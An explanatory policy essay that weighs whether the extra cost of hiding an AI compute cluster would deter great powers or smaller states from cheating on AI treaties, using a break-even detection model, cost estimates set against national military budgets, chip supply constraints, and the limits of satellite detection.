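# Whether the cost of hiding an AI cluster deters great powers or only smaller states

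## What the question is and how deterrence by cost works

An AI cluster is a group of specialised computer chips, in one data center or several linked ones, that work together on a single job such as training a large AI model. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed treaties under which states would declare their large clusters, open them to monitoring and keep the most dangerous kinds of AI development below an agreed limit. If a state signed such a treaty but left a large cluster off its declaration, that cluster would be hidden. Secrecy would make the project more expensive and less productive, and other states might still discover it. People disagree about whether these drawbacks would deter states from cheating, and which states they would deter. No treaty of this kind is in force and nobody has publicly documented a hidden frontier cluster, so the arguments rely on estimates,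 simple models and the record of earlier weapons treaties.

### Why treaties count chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives five reasons for basing verification on computing power (compute). Frontier models require it. Large clusters are bulky and use a lot of electricity, which makes them easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Chips can't be copied the way algorithms can, so suppliers can withhold them. Inspectors can measure compute in agreed units. Finally, compute is concentrated in a few companies, and Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also identifies chips as the only crucial input to AI that is a physical asset, and therefore the easiest to put under controls that other states can check.

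Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an H100, an AI chip made by the US company Nvidia. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). Treaty proposals set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which the treaty bans or monitors an activity. The threshold can be a total (the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model) or a speed (operations per second). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that forbid training above a specified total. Those totals differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so what counts as a violation varies widely between drafts.

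Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a threshold into three tasks: keeping the use of monitored chips within the rules, making sure newly made chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as thresholds fall, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings, and they conclude that whether verification works at all depends on this search. If it fails, inspectors see only the compute that states choose to show them.

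### Why a state might hide some

The obvious motive for continuing in secret is to gain an advantage by reaching a powerful system first, which a state may be able to do if everyone else has stopped. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both prefer the outcome where neither cheats to the one where both do.

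Fear is the other motive, and it can drive even a government with no wish to dominate anyone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI programmes if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. The two motives reinforce each other when monitoring is poor. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that weak monitoring deters cheating less, makes it more likely to succeed, and gives each party a reason to cheat before the other does.

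"Great power" here means the United States or China, and in the historical cases the Soviet Union or Russia. A smaller state is any state without a great power's budget, chip supply and military standing, though some smaller states are rich. Many smaller states have few AI chips, so they would have to obtain them before they could hide a cluster. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, reports that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation, and that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less computing power than a single Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana.

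### What secrecy costs, and three views of whether it deters

The concealment penalty is everything a state gives up by building a cluster in secret rather than openly. It has three parts, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

- The cost premium is the money, stated as a multiple of what the same cluster would cost in the open. A cluster that costs four times as much in secret has a premium of four.
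- The capability penalty is the computing power and research progress that a hidden project lacks compared with open ones. A state can pay the premium in full and still end up with a project too small or too slow to matter.
- Exposure to detection is the risk that other parties learn of the cluster in time to respond. They might do so through intelligence, through a whistleblower, or through a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected undeclared site made at another party's demand.

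On one view, the extra cost of hiding a cluster deters every state, because no government, however rich, would pay several times the normal price for a worse cluster. On a second view, it deters only smaller states, because a great power can absorb a cost that would ruin a smaller state's budget. On a third view, the cost matters little to any state, and deterrence depends mainly on the chance of discovery and what the other parties do afterwards.

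*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state willing to absorb the extra cost could plausibly build the design it studies, but that the result would be "strategically uneconomic", sensible only for an operator that puts concealment ahead of cost and performance. This is a strong argument against a company building such a site, but a weaker one against a government doing so, because concealment is what a government violating a treaty would be paying for.

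### The decision rule

A simple calculation makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a government compares cheating with staying honest, and set the value of staying honest at zero. Let G be the gain from a hidden cluster that nobody discovers, L the loss if others catch the violation, C the full cost of the cluster (premium included), and p the detection probability, meaning the chance that other parties discover the violation in time to respond. The government pays C either way. With probability 1 − p it collects G, and with probability p it suffers L. Cheating pays when

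(1 − p)G − pL − C > 0.

Multiplying out and moving the terms in p to one side gives G − C > p(G + L), and so cheating pays only while

p < (G − C) / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even detection probability, above which a state expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. A treaty designer wants this probability to be low because inspectors then need to catch fewer violations to make cheating an expected loss.

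Each part of the concealment penalty changes a different term in the formula. The premium raises C, the capability penalty lowers G, and exposure raises p. The loss L depends on what other governments choose to do, so it is not part of the penalty in the same way.

This example uses invented numbers, in billions of dollars. A great power expects to gain 500 from an undetected cluster and to lose 500 if caught. A smaller state expects to gain 30 and to lose 100. The cluster costs 5 to build openly and 20 to build in secret, so the premium for secrecy is a factor of four. The table gives each state's break-even probability for these losses and some alternatives.

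| Invented case | Great power (G = 500) | Smaller state (G = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| C = 5, original loss (500 or 100) | 49.5% | 19% |
| C = 20, original loss | 48% | 8% |
| C = 5, loss doubled (1,000 or 200) | 33% | 11% |
| C = 5, no response (L = 0) | 99% | 83% |
| C = 20, no response (L = 0) | 96% | 33% |

Quadrupling the cost of hiding a cluster does little to deter the great power. Inspectors would still need to catch nearly half of all violations, down from half. For the smaller state, the same increase cuts the required detection rate by more than half, a larger reduction than doubling the punishment would achieve. So far, these results fit the view that cost deters only smaller states.

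Adding a dollar to the price of hiding (C) deters both states more than adding a dollar to the penalty (L), because a state that cheats pays the price for certain and the penalty only if caught. An extra billion on C lowers the great power's break-even probability by 0.1 percentage points, about twice the effect of an extra billion on L. The premium fails to deter the great power because it is only 15 billion, while the gain and the loss are 500 billion each. To rule out cheating by price alone, C would have to reach the full gain (G) of 500 billion.

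The contrast in the table therefore comes more from the assumed stakes than from wealth. If the smaller state's gain is 500, perhaps because it believes its survival is in question, and its loss stays at 100, its break-even probability is 82.5% at the lower price and 80% at the higher one, so the premium no longer deters it either. The formula leaves out the simpler case of a state that wants to cheat but cannot raise the money or get the chips. Price can stop such a state whatever the odds of detection, but whether it does depends on the state's actual budget.

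### A published version of the same trade-off

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) develops a fuller model of a pause in AI development between a leading and a following power. In the worked example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each side, a secret advance that the rival does not answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If the rival catches a cheat in time, the agreement collapses and both sides return to the race, with no further penalty for the cheat.

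These payoffs already include the cost of development, so the break-even probability of detection is the gain from cheating (3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7) divided by the gain plus the loss (0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2), or about 32%. Detection therefore doesn't have to be close to certain to deter cheating. But detection at this level only affects the incentive to cheat, and Gan points out that a government that went ahead anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Someone who thinks one undetected breakout would be a catastrophe will want far more monitoring than is needed to reach the break-even probability.

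Gan also makes p depend on time. If inspectors make findings at a steady average rate of m per month, and the other side has w months in which a response would still help, the chance of catching a violation in time is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start of Gan's pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so about 0.032 findings per month is enough for a 32% chance. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower who starts cheating later catches up faster, and after 24 months the window has shrunk to 5.74 months. The same rate of findings would then give only about a 17% chance, and deterrence would fail even though neither the treaty nor the cost of cheating had changed.

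### Where the rule is weak

G can only be guessed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the incentive to defect as how much defecting raises the probability of winning the AI race, weighed against the added risk of catastrophe once the race restarts. Putting a number on this requires knowing how much a hidden cluster improves the odds of winning and what winning is worth, and nobody knows either. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control in the model. A government deciding whether to cheat would also be guessing, and its guess could be far higher than an outside analyst's.

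A similar problem affects p, the chance of being caught, because a government is deterred by what it believes that chance to be. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises this point against a related proposal, in which states would deter each other from pursuing superintelligence by threatening sabotage. The threat depends on rivals being able to track each other's progress, which is harder than the proposal's supporters acknowledge.

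The rule also assumes that being caught cancels the gain, but a project caught late may already have delivered some or all of it. If the great power in the invented example has already gained half of its 500 when it is discovered, the formula becomes (G − C) / (G/2 + L), and at the lower price its break-even probability rises from 49.5% to 66%. In Gan's model, a cheat who starts at month 12 of the pause catches up in 8.6 months, so an alarm that takes ten months comes after the cheat has overtaken the leader.

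The most serious weakness, to my mind the one on which the rest depends, is L.

L exists only if other governments respond. Without a response, the great power's break-even probability is 99%, so detection hardly matters. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at discovery, leaving open what response would follow and what would make it a deterrent. Gan requires the threat to be credible, meaning that a government that discovers a violation must prefer restarting its own programme to sitting still. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Governments' responses to earlier violations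 by great powers, such as the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, are therefore some of the best available evidence on the size of L.

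## A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips priced against national budgets

The hypothetical example in the previous section put an open cluster at $5 billion and a secret one at $20 billion. Published prices support the $5 billion figure, but $20 billion looks too high, at least for a state that can buy chips at the ordinary price, because most of the cost of an AI data center is equipment that costs about the same anywhere.

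### What an open cluster costs

Analysts usually price data centers by the gigawatt, since cost rises roughly in line with the electricity the computers can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation tracks large data centers, uses a rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the capacity that serves the computing equipment but not the cooling. Of this, $26 billion is for servers and network equipment, and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. At this rate, a 130-megawatt cluster of 100,000 H100 chips costs about $4.9 billion.

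*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus, xAI's AI cluster and the most powerful in the world in March 2025, at $7 billion. Colossus then had the computing power of about 200,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, which works out at $3.5 billion of hardware per 100,000. This is close to the $3.4 billion given by the rate of $26 billion per gigawatt.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a finer breakdown by the research firm Bernstein. Generators and turbines take about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%. The table below applies these shares to Epoch AI's totals. This mixes two models, so the smaller figures are rough. The last column shows costs for a site at today's frontier, xAI's newer cluster in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the cluster has 946 megawatts of IT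 power, the computing power of 1.11 million H100s and a capital cost of $35.8 billion.

| Part of the bill | Share | 100,000 H100s, 130 MW | Colossus 2, 946 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | 68% | $3.4B | $24.5B |
| Power equipment | 15% | $0.7B | $5.4B |
| Cooling | 4% | $0.2B | $1.4B |
| Building, land and the rest | 13% | $0.6B | $4.5B |
| Total | 100% | $4.9B | $35.8B |

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents costs far more with Chinese chips than with newer Nvidia chips. At Colossus 2, which uses the Nvidia chips, that much computing power costs $3.2 billion and needs 85 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2026 it reached the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with 170 megawatts of IT power and an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. Scaled up to 100,000, that is $7.9 billion and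 210 megawatts. But Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every kind of chip, so its Horinger figure reflects how much electricity Huawei's chips need, not what Huawei charges.

Estimates of the price per gigawatt also vary, from Bernstein's $35 billion to Nvidia's $50–60 billion. In Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the chairman of Foxconn, a large maker of AI servers, puts a site with Nvidia's latest generation at $47 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI expects the estimates of IT power in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that range alone would put the cost between $26 billion and $50 billion. The rest of this section uses $5 billion for the smaller cluster and $36 billion for the larger one, and an error of 40% in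 either would not change which states can pay.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s was the world's largest in September 2024. The record size has since doubled about every seven months, and such a cluster now has about an eleventh of the computing power of Colossus 2. For $5 billion, a cheating state could secretly repeat roughly what the leading companies were doing two years ago, and for $36 billion it could match what they are doing now. The price of keeping up is rising quickly, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 itself to reach $58 billion in early 2027.

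### How much secrecy adds

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study of data center economics, point out that computing equipment sells at similar prices worldwide and makes up most of the capital cost, so differences in land and labour between countries have little effect on the total. The same reasoning applies to a hidden site, which uses the same chips as a declared one. It may need unusual construction, its own power supply and more expensive cooling, but these fall within the smaller, non-computing share of the cost.

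Let s be the share of the open price that goes on chips and network, and suppose that secrecy makes everything else cost k times as much. If the open price is P, the state pays sP for the chips and k(1 − s)P for the rest. Dividing by P gives the cost premium:

M = s + (1 − s)k.

With s = 0.7 and k = 5, the premium is 0.7 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. Epoch AI's current rate gives s = 26/38, or 0.68, which raises the premium to 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a higher earlier estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, but computing hardware made up the same share, at $30 billion.

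Because k is a guess, the formula is more useful for finding how large k must be to produce a given total. To double the whole bill, secrecy would have to make the building, power and cooling 4.2 times as expensive as usual. Tripling the bill would take a factor of 7.3, and quintupling it almost 14. The invented example, in which the bill quadruples, implies that a state pays more than ten times the normal price for everything except the computers, which is conceivable for an exotic site but seems excessive for an ordinary one.

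The share s varies by country. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates the cost of a 400-megawatt data center in each country, assuming construction costs $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. It also estimates the cost of a Chinese site filled with the H200, an Nvidia chip that Washington has decided to let China buy. The table adds the premium for k = 5 and the extra money a state would pay for secrecy.

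| 400 MW site | Hardware | Construction | s | Premium at k = 5 | Extra cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Nvidia GB200 | $5.6B | $4.0B | 0.58 | 2.7 | $16.0B |
| China, Huawei | $4.2B | $2.4B | 0.63 | 2.5 | $9.6B |
| China, Nvidia H200 | $13.8B | $2.4B | 0.85 | 1.6 | $9.6B |

The extra cost is $9.6 billion at both Chinese sites, but the premium as a multiple is 1.6 at the site with H200s and 2.5 at the other, only because the H200s cost more to begin with. A low multiple can go with a large extra cost, so comparing states in dollars is safer. ChinaTalk's hardware figures are theoretical maximums based on how many machines the power supply could support, and according to the article, Huawei could not make enough of them.

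Secrecy can still raise the price of the chips themselves. If the state has to buy them illicitly and pays m times the normal price, the premium becomes

M = ms + (1 − s)k.

With k at 5 and s at 0.68, a 50% mark-up on the chips (m = 1.5) raises the premium from 2.3 to 2.6, and doubling their price raises it to 2.9. Chips have about twice the weight of everything else in the formula, so doubling their price adds as much to the total cost as raising k from 5 to about 7. The mark-up applies mainly to smaller states under export controls, because the United States doesn't need a black market to get American chips and China can buy from Huawei.

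A hidden site that is hard to repair might also need spare hardware. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that only a well-resourced state willing to accept large added costs and delays could hide a cluster on the seabed.

Running costs matter less than the purchase price. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt American site costs $8.5 billion a year, most of it the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. Its assumptions about electricity prices and use imply a power bill of about $0.6 billion a year, so a state could pay several times the normal rate for electricity and still spend less on power than on chips. If the chips last three years, the annual cost rises to $13 billion, and if they last seven, it falls to $7 billion. Because chips wear out or become outdated, a government that wants a hidden cluster to stay useful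 has to plan on buying most of it again, with whatever mark-up and risk of detection the first purchase involved.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its life, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Most of that is lost revenue, which doesn't apply to a secret government project with no customers. But such a project would still fall behind its rivals. While the record for cluster size keeps doubling every seven months, a cluster that opens a year late is about 3.3 times smaller relative to the leaders than its builders intended. An effective treaty would stop the leaders from growing and mostly remove this disadvantage, so delay would hurt a state that cheated while everyone else complied less than it would hurt a state in an open race.

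### The bill against national budgets

The next table gives the one-off cost of each cluster, at one, two, three and five times the open price, as a percentage of a single year's military budget in five states. The budgets are 2024 estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Saudi Arabia represents rich smaller states, and Pakistan and Iran represent poorer ones. The last column instead uses the $670 billion that, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the largest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026.

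| Cluster and total price | United States ($997B) | China ($314B) | Saudi Arabia ($80.3B) | Pakistan ($10.2B) | Iran ($7.9B) | Largest US tech firms ($670B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, ×1: $5B | 0.5% | 1.6% | 6% | 49% | 63% | 0.7% |
| ×2: $10B | 1.0% | 3.2% | 12% | 98% | 127% | 1.5% |
| ×3: $15B | 1.5% | 4.8% | 19% | 147% | 190% | 2.2% |
| ×5: $25B | 2.5% | 8.0% | 31% | 245% | 316% | 3.7% |
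| Near a gigawatt, ×1: $36B | 3.6% | 11% | 45% | 353% | 456% | 5.4% |
| ×2: $72B | 7.2% | 23% | 90% | 706% | 911% | 11% |
| ×3: $108B | 11% | 34% | 134% | 1,059% | 1,367% | 16% |
| ×5: $180B | 18% | 57% | 224% | 1,765% | 2,278% | 27% |

The United States could easily afford to hide 100,000 chips. Even at five times the open price, the cluster would cost 2.5% of one year's military budget, spread over about two years of construction. China could also afford it without much change to its budget. In the decision rule, C is therefore small next to any gain that a great power would think worth breaking a treaty for.

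Saudi Arabia could also pay. At the formula's premium of 2.3, the smaller cluster costs about $11 billion, or 14% of the kingdom's annual military budget. That is a significant expense, but a government could find the money for something it considered vital. For Pakistan or Iran, $11 billion is more than a year's military spending. Even an open cluster is prohibitively expensive for them, or close to it, so the added cost of secrecy does little to change their decision. The premium therefore changes the decision for a fairly narrow group of states, those that could afford $5 billion but not $11 billion, or $36 billion but not $80 billion.

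Military budgets are an imperfect measure of what a government can spend on a cluster. A government can draw on other money, and SIPRI converts budgets at market exchange rates, which understate what a poorer country can buy at home. This matters for local labour and concrete, but not for chips, which sell at world prices. Spending by technology companies also shows that military budgets are far from the limit of what an economy can devote to computing. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned $600–700 billion for 2026. The four companies together spend about two-thirds as much as the Pentagon, and the money comes from private investors who expect a return.

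### Where the price becomes heavy for a great power

A cost counts as heavy here if it reaches a tenth of one year's military budget, which is about $100 billion for the United States and $31 billion for China. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a cost that large would force other programmes to shrink, and their defenders would object.

If a secret cluster costs 2.3 times as much as an open one, $100 billion buys a secret cluster that would cost $44 billion in the open. At Colossus 2's prices, that is about 1.2 gigawatts, or the computing power of 1.4 million H100s. The United States could therefore hide a cluster as large as any that operates today for about $81 billion, or 8% of its military budget, without the cost becoming heavy by this standard. China's $31 billion buys a secret cluster that would cost $14 billion in the open, or about 370 megawatts. With Huawei's chips, at Epoch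 AI's estimated cost for Horinger, that is only about 175,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 430,000 with newer Nvidia chips.

By this measure, the bill becomes heavy for China at about an eighth of the computing power at which it becomes heavy for the United States, even though both are great powers. The gap comes partly from China's smaller budget and partly from its less efficient chips. A different threshold for "heavy" would change both figures but not the ratio between them.

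If clusters keep growing, price may eventually restrain the United States too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading cluster in June 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, if past trends continue. If hardware stays the same share of the total cost, the whole site would cost about $290 billion to build openly and $660 billion to build secretly. The secret site would cost two-thirds as much as the current American military budget and more than twice as much as China's. Power might become the obstacle before money does, since 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors.

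These costs matter for where a treaty sets its compute threshold. Cost deters a great power only if useful cheating requires a cluster at or beyond the present frontier. If a few thousand chips, or even 100,000, would be enough to do something dangerous, the cost deters neither the United States nor China. A low threshold would ban more activities but would not make them expensive enough to deter either country.

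### What stops a rich smaller state

Judging by the budget table, Saudi Arabia could afford a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, but it doesn't make advanced AI chips and would need someone to sell them to it. American export controls give Washington a say over who receives Nvidia's products. *The Compute Coalition* describes a Biden-era rule that would have based each country's level of access to advanced chips partly on its security relationship with the United States, and recommends a more durable version negotiated with allies.

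The United Arab Emirates shows what a rich smaller state can build when it has access to American chips. Epoch AI expects the Stargate UAE site, which the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI will use, to reach the equivalent of 250,000 H100s in December 2026 and two million in 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the Emirates take about 22 months to bring a data center from approval to first operation, slightly less than the United States. Money, power and construction do not seem to be serious obstacles there, but the Emirates could not replace the supply of American chips if Washington withdrew it.

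Smuggling is the obvious way around export controls, and the available estimates suggest it can reach the necessary scale. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. The median would be enough to fill a cluster of the size priced here if one buyer got all the chips, but they went to many buyers in a country with a large technology industry and high demand. A smaller state using the same kind of channel to fill one hidden cluster would need most of the number of chips that, on this estimate, were smuggled to all of China's buyers in a year. It could no doubt pay the mark-up, but it is much less certain that it could get enough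 chips.

This barrier has a significant gap, because export controls restrict new purchases and not the chips that states already hold. Suppliers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents to customers by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a cluster of 100,000 is 0.7% of that. A state that had imported chips legally before signing a treaty could leave some of them off its declaration instead of smuggling in more. Chips whose owners nobody has identified could also go undeclared. The supply barrier is therefore much stronger against Pakistan or Iran than against the Emirates, whose legal stock will soon be more than twice the size of such a cluster.

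Engineers and industrial capacity are harder to assess. A data center needs few staff. ChinaTalk reports about 500 full-time staff at Microsoft's 400-megawatt site in Wisconsin, and between a few dozen and a hundred at other facilities. But the skills they need are scarce even in the United States, where Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn of a possible shortage of data center engineers. Transformers, turbines and circuit breakers are also in short supply, and a country without its own manufacturers has to wait for them along with other buyers.

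Europe has both money and engineers, but it has been slow to build large AI sites. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them under its Gigafactories initiative, and a year later nobody had begun construction. Meanwhile, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, went from its first delivery of Nvidia chips to about 100,000 installed within six months. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute most of these delays to permits, grid connections and lengthy consultation, which a government building in secret could often skip. Europe's record is therefore weak evidence that a lack of industrial capacity would stop a rich state, and chips remain the likelier obstacle.

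### How far chips constrain China

China can make its own AI chips. Among smaller states, perhaps only chip producers such as Taiwan or South Korea could do so on any scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

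A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 11% of Huawei's production for the year, and Horinger shows that China can assemble nearly that much domestic computing power in one place. But a hidden copy of Colossus 2 would take all of Huawei's output for about 15 months at its 2026 rate, leaving nothing for the declared data centers that Chinese companies depend on. That shortfall would be expensive for the economy and difficult to explain. For the United States, the same cluster would take about 5% of Nvidia's annual output.

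Even Huawei's present output relies partly on foreign parts. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use stockpiled Samsung memory or memory smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 will use other smuggled memory. It expects Huawei to exhaust the stockpile during the year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled memory as China's whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

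Chinese companies already have money that they cannot turn into computing power. ChinaTalk reports that many data centers in China stand idle, partly for want of advanced chips, and that Tencent, one of the country's largest technology firms, cut its capital spending by 25% in a year because it could not get enough of them. A shortage that holds back Tencent in the open market can also hold back a secret programme competing for the same supply. A government could give its own project priority, but that would leave fewer chips for everybody else.

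American policy can loosen or tighten this constraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 3% of those exports. Doubling or tripling the price of a secret building would affect what China could do very little compared with exports on that scale.

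Much of the deterrence that people tend to attribute to price thus comes from limited access to chips. This can stop a rich smaller state that could easily pay, provided it doesn't already have a large stock, and it limits how big a cluster China could hide without leaving its own industry short of chips. It does not restrain the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI computing power and controls the exports. A treaty that relied on chip controls to prevent cheating would bind its parties very unequally, since the United States is best placed to enforce the controls and could also evade them most easily.

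## Searching for undeclared clusters of different sizes

A great power can afford a hidden cluster, so if the need for secrecy deters it at all, the most likely reason is the risk of discovery. That risk depends heavily on the cluster's size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody were trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state does try to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

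Clusters in that range are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would nearly equal OpenAI's total at the end of 2023, but only about 6% of its total two years later.

### What shows from above

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment becomes less distinctive as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, yet it fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of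 them next to such a small building looks odd. Smaller sites use cooling equipment that many ordinary buildings also have.

The table lists these signs alongside the time each cluster would need to reach two of the training limits in draft treaties. The times are based on the assumption that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed at 16-bit precision.

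| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling too large for the building | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Large halls, power and cooling equipment | 3 days | 10 months |

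Whether satellites can help enforce a treaty depends largely on where the treaty sets its limit. If the limit is 10^27 operations, a single site too small for satellites to find is also too slow to exceed it in any useful time. If the limit is 10^25, a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed it within a year, and nobody could identify that cluster from above.

This comparison assumes that all the computing happens at one site. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training could let several groups of, say, 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. But splitting a project also gives searchers more sites to find. If each of ten sites had an independent 5% chance of being discovered in a year, searchers would have about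 a 40% chance of finding at least one.

The visible sign is cooling, so the 10,000 figure is in effect a limit of about 10 megawatts, and newer chips fit more computing power within it. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, that data center has the computing power of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts and should reach 904,000 on 395 megawatts in late 2028. At those ratios, a 10-megawatt site holds about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and would hold 23,000 in 2028. With Huawei's less efficient chips, the site would hold only about 4,800, so a hidden Chinese cluster built from domestic chips would be easier to see than an equally powerful one built from Nvidia's.

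Satellite images also have limits at larger sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50–100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visible signs. Images cannot show the chips inside, and the report cites an earlier argument by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that analysts can't easily work out the chips' number, type or power use from above. But the images did reveal mismatches between companies' announcements and activity at the sites, which is the sort of check a treaty needs.

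Other physical methods depend more on the cooperation of the country being searched. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can refuse to let them fly over. Electricity records can show the steady, round-the-clock demand typical of a data center, but a state that is hiding one is unlikely to hand over accurate records. Even accurate records would leave many candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably incomplete, of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and factories and cryptocurrency mines can have similar demand. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

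### The test behind the 10,000 figure

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 is based on a single open study, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). Clymer built a program to identify data centers in satellite images and tested it on known sites. It identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

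The sample therefore contains no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, or roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. The program might work well in that range or fail completely. Four misses are also too few to show that the program cannot find small sites. Even if it could find half of them, it would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

A perfect detection rate for sites above 10 megawatts means little without the number of sites tested, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. If Clymer tested ten sites and found them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With thirty sites, it could be as high as 10%. If even one hidden cluster would be a concern under a treaty, its verifiers would want a much larger test.

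False alarms matter just as much in a real search. Suppose analysts check 100,000 smaller commercial buildings and begin with those that have a cooling tower. At the American rate of 3%, they would have 3,000 candidates. They could dismiss many of these by checking the type and size of the towers, but a search for one illegal site could still produce hundreds of legal ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter, then gathering other evidence.

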